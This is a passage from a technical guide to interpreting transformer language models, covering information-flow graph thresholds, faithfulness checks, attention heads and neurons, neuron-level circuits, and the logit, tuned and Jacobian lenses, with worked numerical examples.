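Because the importances at each vector sum to one, τ limits how many terms can pass. At most 24 terms can exceed 0.04, 33 can exceed 0.03, and 99 can exceed 0.01. Fewer usually pass because the residual connection accounts for part of the total. If it accounts for 70%, as in the invented case, at most seven other terms can exceed 0.04 and 29 can exceed 0.01.

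The same τ is also stricter on longer prompts and on models with more heads, because importance is divided among more terms. At the end of a 14-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, the average attention-step term has an importance of 1/169, or 0.6%. In a model with 32 heads per layer and a 100-token prompt, there are 3,201 terms and the average is 0.03%. If twenty positions each supply 2% of a vector, they make up 40% of it together, but τ = 0.03 (3%) removes them all unless the code adds them up first.

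Feed-forward blocks pass the threshold more easily than attention heads do, because a block's contribution is measured against only one other term, the residual stream before it, while a head's is measured alongside those of every other head and position in the same step. Ferrando and Voita suggest that one could set separate thresholds for blocks and heads, but they didn't try it. With a single threshold, a graph with many feed-forward blocks and few attention lines may just reflect this difference.

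For a short prompt in GPT-2 Small, 0.04 is a sensible starting value for the threshold τ. Lowering it in steps to 0.01 shows when each connection appears, and a short loop around `build_full_graph` can run through the values. The connections already present at 0.04 are the first to investigate. A comparison of two prompts should use a τ fixed in advance and prompts of the same length, or it will partly measure length.

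To check whether the route is big enough to produce the prediction, Kervadec and colleagues set every connection outside the graph to zero, rerun the model and compare the new probabilities with the old ones. They measure the change with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 60% and "John" 10%, and the reduced model gives them 50% and 20%, with every other probability unchanged. The distance is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. Repeating this for many thresholds gives a curve of error against graph size, from which the user can choose the smallest graph with a tolerable error.

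The two papers give very different impressions of how small that graph can be. In the first, the error fell roughly linearly as the graph grew. At one threshold, the graphs for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged 30% of all connections, which was enough to recover at least the most likely token. Kervadec and colleagues concluded that the most important connections are often not sufficient to reproduce the output.

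In the second paper, Kervadec and colleagues converted sizes into shares at each vector and replaced τ with a fixed number of connections. The search starts at the top and repeatedly adds the available connection with the highest share until it reaches that number. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the connections were now enough to produce the most likely token, and the researchers suggest this as the smallest scale for a basically faithful circuit.

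The inputs also differed, with sentences of about 40 words instead of 20. Even so, the drop from 30% to 0.1% is a reason for caution about treating a graph's size as a fact about the model, because the size depends heavily on how the method ranks and collects connections.

The 0.1% rule doesn't work for small cases either. On the 100-token example, it allows about 5,000 connections, too many to read on a screen. On the Mary and John sentence, it allows 14, fewer than the 24 needed for a path from the top of GPT-2 Small to the embeddings.

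Predictions also differ in how much of the model they need, so a threshold that suits one prompt may be too high for another. Kervadec and colleagues found that predictions with more spread-out probabilities tended to need larger graphs, though the correlation averaged only 0.22.

The check takes far longer than the trace. For a 13-billion-parameter model, scoring the connections for 100 inputs took a little over two hours, and testing 26 graph sizes on each input took 32 hours. Setting connections to zero can also push the model into states it doesn't normally reach, so some of the error may come from the test itself. The check requires TransformerLens, NNsight or similar code.

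### Limits that follow from the formula

The score measures contributions to a vector, not to the model's choice between two words. Neither formula uses the unembedding matrix, so the route for the final "to" is the same whether the user wants to know why the model chose "Mary" or why it didn't choose "John". *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) calls the score "target-agnostic" for this reason. This is also why the generic head in the toy model could score so high without affecting the choice of name.

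Proximity also gives no weight to terms that oppose the sum, though unlike InTraVisTo's default score, it does distinguish them from terms that lengthen the stream. In one dimension, adding 3 to a stream of 10 gives the new term a share of 3/13, or 23%, while adding −3 gives the new term zero and the old stream 100%. This is odd if a component's function is to erase something, since a feed-forward block that removes almost a third of the stream could be missing from the graph.

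A large component can receive too little credit even when it points in the same direction as the sum. Suppose three components write 10, −7 and 1, again in one dimension, so the sum is 4. The first overshoots the sum by 6 and scores zero, and the second opposes the sum and also scores zero. The third therefore gets an importance of 100%, even though removing the first would change the sum from 4 to −6. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, so a component would have to overshoot in many of them to lose all its credit, but it can easily lose some.

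Adding up the heads' proximities can also hide cancellation. Suppose one head brings 2 from "Mary" and another brings −2, so their net contribution is zero. If the total sum is 4, the first head has a proximity of 2 and the second has a proximity of 0, so the connection from "Mary" still gets a positive score.

Each score is also local, measuring a term's share of the next vector rather than of the prediction. Suppose the stream at "Mary" supplies 5% of a vector at the final position, and a head in a lower layer supplies 60% of the stream at "Mary". Both pass the threshold τ = 0.04, and the head's score is much higher, but it supplies only 3% of the vector at the final position through this path (0.60 × 0.05). The original ALTI method combines scores across layers in this way, but Ferrando and Voita use only its one-step score. Importance scores alone are therefore not a reliable way to rank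 a component near the bottom of the graph against one near the top.

Finally, the formula takes attention weights as given. It can show that a head brought a large vector from "Mary", but not why the head put its weight there. The steering head in the toy model matters because it changes where the copying head attends, but the formula measures only the small signal that the steering head adds to the stream. If that signal falls below the threshold, the route omits the steering head, however much it changes the answer.

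ALTI-Logit, an older related method, avoids the first of these problems. It attributes the logit difference between two candidate words to the input tokens, so its scores concern the choice between those words. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) tested it on grammatical choices where linguists know which earlier word determines the correct answer, and it identified that word more consistently than common gradient and deletion methods did. However, a model could use a different cue from the one a linguist would. ALTI-Logit also treats the attention weights as constants, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes in extending it to the Llama family. To learn why a head attended to "Mary", a researcher has to change the head's input and see whether its attention changes.

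## Picking out individual attention heads and neurons

In a route through GPT-2 Small, an attention line can represent up to 12 heads, and a feed-forward block contains 3,072 neurons. The LM Transparency Tool ranks the heads and neurons by importance, but finding out what the largest contributors do takes more work, because a single prompt may show only one of the functions of a head or neuron.

### The head behind a connection

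A head can be important at a step without carrying the connection being traced. In the invented example from the previous section, each of the two heads supplies 15% of the vector at "to". But head 1 supplies 12 of the 14 percentage points that come from "Mary", while most of head 2's share comes from "to" itself. A researcher tracing how the name reached the end of the sentence should therefore start with head 1. If seven heads had each supplied 2 of those 14 points, the researcher should start with all seven as a group.

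Within a single head, the attention map and the contribution map can rank tokens in opposite orders. Suppose a head divides its attention between the first token and a name:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of the transformed vector | Length of what the head adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Name | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |

The name gets a ninth as much attention as the first token but contributes almost seven times as much to the head's output. Many real heads also put their spare attention on the first token when they have no useful information to move. The transformed vector there is short, so it adds little to the output.

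The contribution map uses the importance formula, which assigns zero importance to terms that oppose the sum, so the map can be empty even if the head wrote something. A short script can check this by measuring the lengths of the vectors the head wrote.

### Reading a head's function from its weights

The contribution map describes one prompt, but the head's value-output matrix, W_OV, is the same for every prompt. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simpler operations, so that for any input vector x

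x · W_OV = sum over k of s_k · (x · u_k) · v_k

Each operation measures how much of the input direction u_k the vector contains, multiplies that by a strength s_k (the singular value), and writes the result along the output direction v_k. The input directions are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. In GPT-2 Small, W_OV is a 768-by-768 matrix, but each head reduces the vector to 64 numbers before producing its output, so at most 64 strengths are above zero.

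Suppose a head's two largest strengths are 5 and 0.5, and the input contains 0.4 of u₁ and 1 of u₂. The head then writes 2 units of v₁ and 0.5 units of v₂. The first operation contributes most of the output even though the input contains less of u₁ than of u₂.

To see what an output direction means, a researcher can project it onto the vocabulary, as the next section explains, and list the tokens it promotes. Ferrando and Voita did this for heads in Llama 2 that were important mainly on code, and found that the leading directions promoted tokens typical of code. The token lists are useful confirmation because they came from the weights alone, while the importance scores came from running the model on text.

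Reversing the signs of both u_k and v_k in the decomposition leaves the operation unchanged, so the tokens at the bottom of the list can be as informative as those at the top. When two strengths are nearly equal, the individual directions are close to arbitrary, and only the plane they span is meaningful. A strong operation may do nothing on a given prompt if the input has no component along its input direction. W_OV describes only what the head writes, not where it attends, which depends on two other matrices. These produce a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position the head can attend to.

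### The neurons behind a feed-forward block

The output of a feed-forward block is also a sum:

block output = sum over neurons of (activation · output vector) + bias

The bias is a fixed vector that belongs to no neuron, and many recent models leave it out. Here is an invented block with three neurons and no bias:

| Neuron | Activation | Output vector | Contribution | Importance within the block |
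|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.6) | 41% |
| B | 1.5 | (2, 1) | (3, 1.5) | 59% |
| C | 4 | (−0.5, 0.25) | (−2, 1) | 0% |

The block writes (1.6, 3.1). Neuron A is four times as active as neuron B but contributes less because its output vector is short. Neuron C is the second most active and writes a longer vector than A, but it scores zero because its vector mostly opposes the sum. A tool that ranked neurons by activation would put B last, even though B contributes more than A or C.

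Activations can also be negative, and in gated models they are often large in both directions. A neuron with a negative activation subtracts its output vector instead of adding it, so it suppresses whatever it would otherwise promote. Researchers therefore often describe a neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately.

In a block with thousands of neurons, the top ten may supply only a small part of the output. Adding up the shares of the neurons on a shortlist shows whether they account for most of the block's output.

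### Checking a component on other text

Once a tool has picked out a head, the next step is to see what the head does on other text. HeadVis collects text on which a head attends strongly. Luger and colleagues used it to study heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic model.

Earlier researchers had studied one of these heads for its role in tracking line width, where it attends from each line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that the head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two pieces of years, such as "1" and "776" for 1776. The team then ran a principal component analysis, which plots vectors along the few directions in which they vary most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters.

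Even after that, the examples wrongly suggested that the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Another head attends mostly between places and people, and it tends to link those that don't belong together. For example, it attends from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", with one foreign city in each list. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

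The same head once attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The passage was about Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. In any information-flow route, then, a line that starts at one word may carry information about another, and the user has to follow the route further down to find out which.

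The public HeadVis code doesn't let users type in new sentences or rank all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, though the team relied on both functions. A short TransformerLens script can do both for an open model.

Lin and Chanin used the head rankings in Neuronpedia's version to search the 192 heads of Qwen3.5-0.8B for an induction head. An induction head continues a repeated sequence by attending to the token that followed the current token last time. In a passage that repeated the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", the head they found attended each time to the next piece of the name in an earlier occurrence.

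Neuronpedia's pages for neurons work similarly. A standard page lists the texts that activate a unit most, the tokens it promotes and how often it is active, and lets the user test it on new text. The November 2026 release included 1.3 million explanations from the community, enough for at most 15% of its 8.6 million neurons. For most neurons, the user has to work out a description from the examples.

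A neuron's strongest examples can mislead if it was only moderately active on the prompt under study. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), a toolkit that Neuronpedia added at the same time, includes a good check. Annotators write sentences that should activate a unit if its label is right, along with closely matched sentences that shouldn't, and revise the label if the results don't match. For a neuron labelled "state capitals", one could compare a sentence about Austin as the capital of Texas with one about Austin's music scene.

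ICA Lens uses independent component analysis to find directions in a layer's activations, rather than individual neurons. It looks for directions whose values are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve, for example near zero on most tokens and very large on a few. This is meant to take less compute than training a large set of learned features. Some of the directions closely match features other researchers have published, but many have no close match. The directions describe what a layer's activations contain, but don't identify the head or neuron that put it there.

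### Neurons with several meanings

Critics of neuron-level work usually object that single neurons respond to unrelated things. In one small language model, the same neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts. If so, a top-ranked neuron may be active for a reason its label doesn't cover, and a concept may be spread across many neurons whose individual contributions are too small to rank highly.

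Heads can mix functions too, but Luger and colleagues point out that a head can write different things in different directions, which later components can read separately. A neuron always writes along one line, so later layers can't distinguish its meanings without information from other neurons.

In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the problem with neurons had been greatly exaggerated. In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% of them have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). For the much newer Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Zvi Mowshowitz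 quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything* (2026) and calls it an important update, but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

Whether a neuron has a single meaning depends largely on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that detects the letters "iy", then "diy", and even "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats these as one concept with offshoots. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that this definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does.

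Both sides can be right about the "iy" neuron. Its history is understandable, but someone who found it active on "do it yourself" and relied on the label "iy" would misread the prediction. The new estimates are a good reason to look at neurons, but they come from a preliminary audit, and users still need to check each neuron on the prompt at hand.

### How few neurons can carry a behaviour

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used subject-verb agreement to test whether a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour, whatever each neuron means. In the simplest prompts, "The parents" should lead to "are" and "The parent" to "is". Harder prompts put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should lead to "have". The prompts followed four templates, each with 300 pairs of prompts for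 choosing the neurons and 40 more for testing them.

The researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and set all the others to their average activations. They then measured faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − fully ablated score) / (full model's score − fully ablated score)

where each score is a logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.65 and the fully ablated model 0.5, faithfulness is 3.15/3.5 = 0.9. They also did the reverse, ablating the chosen neurons and keeping the rest, which should leave almost nothing of the behaviour.

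About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, came close to a perfect result on both tests. The paper counts the same neuron at two positions twice, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Only neurons were ablated, however, so the 200 are enough only with every attention head still working.

Much of the improvement came from using the neurons that the nonlinear function acts on. Earlier comparisons had treated each entry of a block's output vector as a "neuron", and circuits built that way were about 100 times larger. This is probably because the function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the model to line up useful distinctions with individual neurons. Nothing comparable favours individual entries of the output vector. CircuitKIT also treats these entries as neurons by default, so changing that setting could make its circuits much smaller.

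The rest came from a scoring method called RelP. For a pair of prompts, a neuron's score is

score = (activation on the prompt − activation on the contrastive prompt) · gradient of the logit difference

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the neuron's activation changes. If the activation is 4 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and the gradient is 0.2, the score is (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.6. This estimates how far the logit difference would fall on the first prompt if the neuron took its value from the second.

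Ordinary gradients can be unreliable in deep models because the slope at one point may not hold over the whole change. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several intermediate points (Arora and colleagues used ten). RelP needs only one backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients. It first freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of the neurons' nonlinear function at their values on the prompt, which leaves mostly additions and multiplications.

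When two quantities are multiplied, RelP halves the gradient each receives. Take a gated neuron with inputs of 2 and 3. The nonlinear function turns the 2 into 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Without halving, RelP would credit each input with the full 5.28, for a total of 10.56. With halving, each input gets 2.64, and the total equals the activation. RelP changes only the gradient calculation, and the researchers ran the final ablation tests on the original model.

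Because RelP freezes the attention weights, it ignores a neuron's effect on where later heads attend, so it would miss a neuron that worked like the steering head in the toy model. The route method has the same limitation.

Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. The features gave somewhat smaller circuits with integrated gradients, but neurons did about as well with RelP. Neurons are also exact, whereas autoencoders reproduce activations imperfectly, and the error has to go into the circuit as an extra node. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the result. The measured comparison didn't include transcoders, which Neuronpedia's circuit tracer uses.

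RelP can also run without contrastive prompts by measuring each activation relative to zero. On the same task, neurons still gave smaller circuits than the alternatives. This makes the method practical for text where nobody can write a good contrastive pair, although the test still used the right and wrong verb forms.

Even a small set of neurons can have far too many connections for a person to read. When the researchers kept only the strongest connections between the top 1,000 neurons, they still needed about 100,000 of them to get above 80% faithfulness.

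In the paper's most readable example, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's top five tokens. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. A single neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

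These interventions are good evidence that some individual neurons have recognisable functions, and they make neuron-level tracing a reasonable alternative for models without transcoders. They don't show that the other 234 neurons are equally clear, because the researchers chose the 23 partly for their descriptions. Even among the 23, one neuron in the "Dallas" group has a description that mainly concerns Houston, and steering the "state" group didn't change the model's top answer.

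## Reading intermediate states with the logit lens

A route or ranking shows which components matter, but not what they output. The quickest way to find out is to turn their vectors into words with the model's output step, which accepts any vector of the right length.

### Applying the output step early

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

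logit lens(h) = softmax(norm(h) · W_U)

Here h is the state at that layer, norm is the normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a probability for every token, as if the remaining layers had added nothing. The logit lens needs no training and uses one matrix multiplication per state.

The method comes from a blog post, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), which applied it to a 48-layer version of GPT-2 reading the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then improved. For example, early guesses for the word after "GPT-3, an" included "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive". By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually already ranked near the top.

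In one of the post's examples, however, the correct word ranked low until the very last layers. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to "say", where GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma". The model must have kept some record of the word before then, but the logit lens didn't show it.

The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still make the same predictions, but the lens would then return gibberish. *interpreting GPT* suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Residual connections pass each vector along unchanged unless a layer adds something, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

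### States, updates and a misleading top token

The LM Transparency Tool applies the logit lens to the residual stream to get the tokens it shows for a circle. For a single block, head or neuron, it projects only that component's update onto the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the component promotes, and the lowest-scoring are the ones it suppresses. These scores are the component's direct effects.

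An example shows how the two readings can differ. Suppose the stream has two entries, the vocabulary has three words, and there is no normalisation. The unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "Mary", (1, 0) for "John" and (0, 1) for "store". The state is (1, 0) before a head adds (−0.2, 1).

| | "Mary" | "John" | "store" | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State before the head | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
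| The head's output | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| State after the head | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The head helps with the task mainly by breaking the tie between the names. It moves "Mary" minus "John" from 0 to 1 and raises the probability of "Mary" from 42% to 55%. Its own top token is "store", however, so someone who read only the list of promoted tokens might call it a head for places. The difference between the two names' vectors is (0, 1), which happens to be the vector for "store", so anything that favours "Mary" over "John" here also promotes "store".

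It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a head with a choice it doesn't affect. A head that writes (2, 0) gives both names a score of 2 and "store" a score of 0. Its list of top tokens looks exactly like that of a head that chooses names, but it contributes nothing to the choice between them. The list only shows which words a vector resembles most. To explain why the model predicts "Mary" and not "John", you need the logit difference, which shows which of the two answers the vector favours.

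### When to apply the final normalisation

In Tufanov and colleagues' tool, the user can choose in the "Graph" menu whether to apply the final normalisation before projecting. In GPT-2, dividing by the standard deviation only makes the probabilities sharper or flatter, but the learned weights can change the ranking. In the toy vocabulary, the state (2, 1) gives "John" a score of 2 and "store" a score of 1. Multiplying by learned weights of 0.5 and 2 changes the state to (1, 2), so the two words swap scores.

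Normalisation makes sense for a residual state, because the model would apply it after the last layer, but it can hide the size of a component's update. A head that writes (−0.002, 0.01) adds a hundredth of what the head in the table adds, but normalising each output separately scales both to the same length and gives them identical scores.

A script can keep the components' outputs comparable in size by dividing each one by the normalisation factor the model used for the full final vector, then applying the learned normalisation weights. Turning normalisation off also keeps the sizes comparable, but it omits the weights unless the loader has already folded them into the unembedding matrix, as the old TransformerLens loader does.

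### What a direct effect leaves out

A head's direct effect is itself a sum over the tokens it attends to. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this to find how much each source token contributes through each head. In the notation of the earlier sections, and again ignoring normalisation:

effect on token y through head h from position j = a_h(i, j) · x(j) · W_OV · w_y

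where w_y is the column of the unembedding matrix for token y. Suppose the head in the table got (0.1, 1.1) from "Mary" and (−0.3, −0.1) from "John". These add up to its output of (−0.2, 1). The part from "Mary" then raises the logit difference by 1.1, and the part from "John" lowers it by 0.1.

All of this assumes that the component acts on the output directly, but many components act through later ones. Suppose an early feed-forward block writes (1, 0), which raises both names equally. A later head puts all its attention on that position, and its matrix swaps the two entries. The head therefore writes (0, 1), which favours "Mary" by 1. The block has no direct effect on the choice but has an effect of 1 through the head.

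*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) therefore recommends multiplying a component's output by the matrices of the later heads it passes through before projecting it onto the vocabulary. According to the paper, without that step the projection shows a side effect, and the interpretation can be illusory even when the words look plausible. The token list for a component like the steering head in the earlier toy model may have nothing to do with that component's function.

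Later components can also erase what earlier ones wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) tested for this by zeroing one component's output in the stream and checking how the outputs of the suspected erasers changed. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), researchers found a head in a four-layer model whose output was about 90% removed by later components. If such a head adds 3 to a logit difference and the erasers subtract 2.7, only 0.3 reaches the output. The head's direct effect is still 3, and the erasers appear to suppress the answer.

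Cancellation also makes it hard to say how many components produced a prediction. Suppose three components add 10, −9 and 1, for a net effect of 2. The first alone supplies more than 90% of the net effect, but reaching 90% of the total with signs ignored takes two. *Through the Looking Glass* found that, on real predictions, the choice of counting convention changed the number of components needed by a factor of hundreds or more. To address this, it pairs direct effects with activation patching.

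### Why early layers are hard to read

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tested this by recording which entries of the residual stream tend to vary together at each layer. In Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, these patterns differed more between layers that were further apart, which the researchers call representational drift. A few entries with very large values increased this drift, but it remained after the researchers removed them.

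For some model families, the logit lens gives nonsense in most layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The LM Transparency Tool includes OPT among its default model families, so an odd reading of an OPT model in that tool may come from the logit lens rather than the model.

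The logit lens can give output that is readable but skewed. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the model's real output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits. So a word may rank highly at some layer because the logit lens favours it on almost any text.

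*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) points to another reason for caution. In early layers, most of the top tokens come from outside the thousand most common, probably because the rest of the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a nearly random choice would give much the same result.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for drift with a small trained step at each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(norm(h · A + b) · W_U)

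The matrix A converts the layer's coordinates to those of the final layer. The vector b represents what the remaining layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. Belrose and colleagues trained A and b so that the result matched the model's final prediction as closely as possible, without changing the model. They trained each layer's A and b for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. For GPT-2 Small, A has 768 × 768 (about 590,000) entries, whereas learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer would require about 38.6 million entries per layer.

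The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens across the models tested, including BLOOM, and it gave sensible words for GPT-Neo in layers where the logit lens failed. It was also much less biased towards particular tokens. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so users may not have to train a new lens for every variant.

The tuned lens can miss intermediate results because it is trained to predict the model's final output, which isn't always what a layer contains. Suppose the model has to work out "Mars" on the way to answering "red". If the early state makes a colour word likely, the tuned lens scores best in training by predicting "red" from that state, and it may never show "Mars".

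Researchers also disagree about the tuned lens's readings of early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* checked these readings and concluded that they reflect information in those layers. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in the first third of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from b. Since b is the same for every input, the words it supplies carry no information about the prompt. The two papers studied different models, so both could be right. A quick check is to set b to zero and see whether the reading remains.

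### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, uses slopes instead of training. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives the change in each entry of one vector for a small change in each entry of another. For layer l, they compute

J_l = average of (change in a final state / change in the state at layer l)

over a thousand prompts, over every position in each prompt, and over the final states at that position and all later ones. The readout is then

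J-lens(h) = softmax(norm(h · J_l) · W_U)

If J_l leaves every vector unchanged, this is just the logit lens.

The toy vocabulary can also show what the matrix does. Suppose an early state is (0, 1). The logit lens gives "Mary" and "store" 1 each and "John" 0. Suppose also that raising the early state's second entry by one unit raises the final state's first entry by 3 in one context and by 1 in another, and its second entry by 0.5 in both. The average effect is (2, 0.5), so without normalisation the J-lens gives "Mary" 2.5, "John" 2 and "store" 0.5. The early state mostly raises the final state's first entry, which counts towards both names' scores, and the logit lens can't detect this effect.

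On the question with "Mars" as an unstated intermediate step, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers of Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and never ranked "Mars" first.

Gurnee and colleagues then built six sets of prompts with known intermediate words that were neither in the prompt nor the next token. The J-lens ranked these words higher than the other two lenses did in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and large for foreign-language prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. On the multi-step facts, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from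 either of the other lenses.

However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and the tuned lens was the best. The tuned lens is therefore the right choice for finding the layer where a prediction settles, and the J-lens is the right choice for finding the steps before it. All three agree in the last few layers.

Unlike the logit lens, which covers only the next word, the J-lens also covers words the model might say later. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited an outside researcher to write, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model may already have recalled "basketball", but the logit lens can easily miss this because "basketball" is unlikely to be the very next word. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the J-lens to the current token, it scored only slightly better than the logit lens,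 although they still found it more readable in the earlier layers.

The reviewer also explains why slopes might work better than a trained fit. A fit learns everything that usually follows from a state, including associations that later layers have yet to compute, while a slope measures the effect of a tiny change in the state, which doesn't set off that extra processing. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the average slope equals the best linear fit when the states follow a multidimensional bell curve. Part of the difference may be that the tuned lens targets only the next token.

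Real states don't follow a bell curve exactly, and no linear map can reproduce the curvature of the layers above. Yan and colleagues found that both errors were larger in the early layers of Qwen3-8B. This may be one reason the J-lens, like the logit lens, gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. They also got better readings by averaging only over the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) instead sorts each layer's states into eight clusters and computes a separate average for each.

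### Outside tests and hosted versions

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to replicate the paper's results on Qwen 3.6 27B. The foreign-language and typing-error tests succeeded, but the rhyme and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker than Claude. On multi-step facts, the J-lens seemed to work at first, but directly swapping the final answer always did better than swapping the intermediate word. The reviewer suspects the questions were too easy. The reviewer recommends the J-lens as a low-effort source of hypotheses, but expects many false positives.

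Other comparisons also favour the J-lens, by margins that depend on the task:

- *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for answers that Minerva-7B held internally but didn't give. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the J-lens found 25 and the logit lens 21. The J-lens also found a few more at every other depth.
- *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, used the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" with a 34-layer Gemma model. "Spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.
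- Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, asked a Gemma model of the same size for the capital of the state containing a given city. At the city's name, the state typically entered the J-lens's top five at layer 7 and the logit lens's at layer 22. A wrong state never entered either.

Most users won't have to compute a J-lens themselves. Neuronpedia has computed J-lenses for dozens of open models and lets visitors try them in the browser. Anthropic has also released its J-lens code under an open licence. MicroLens, an open-source viewer that runs locally, loads the published J-lenses for GPT-2 and Gemma 3 and shows them next to the logit lens. On a laptop, it takes one to four seconds per prompt with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

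For other models, the main computation is one backward pass per prompt for each entry of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses. Ten prompts would require 7,680 backward passes for GPT-2 Small. This computation only has to be done once per model.

### Missing words and unused words

Lincroft and colleagues note that later layers may rely on information that never appears as a top token, so a word's absence doesn't prove that the model isn't using it. All three lenses are also limited to single tokens, so "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words that the reader has to connect.

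The J-lens works especially poorly on words with many meanings, probably because it averages over contexts. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma a list of words and their opposites. The J-lens typically ranked a word only about 200th at that word's own position in layer 4, whereas it ranked country names first or second almost from the first layer. The state clearly encoded the word, since copying the whole state from a prompt with a different word usually changed the answer to match.

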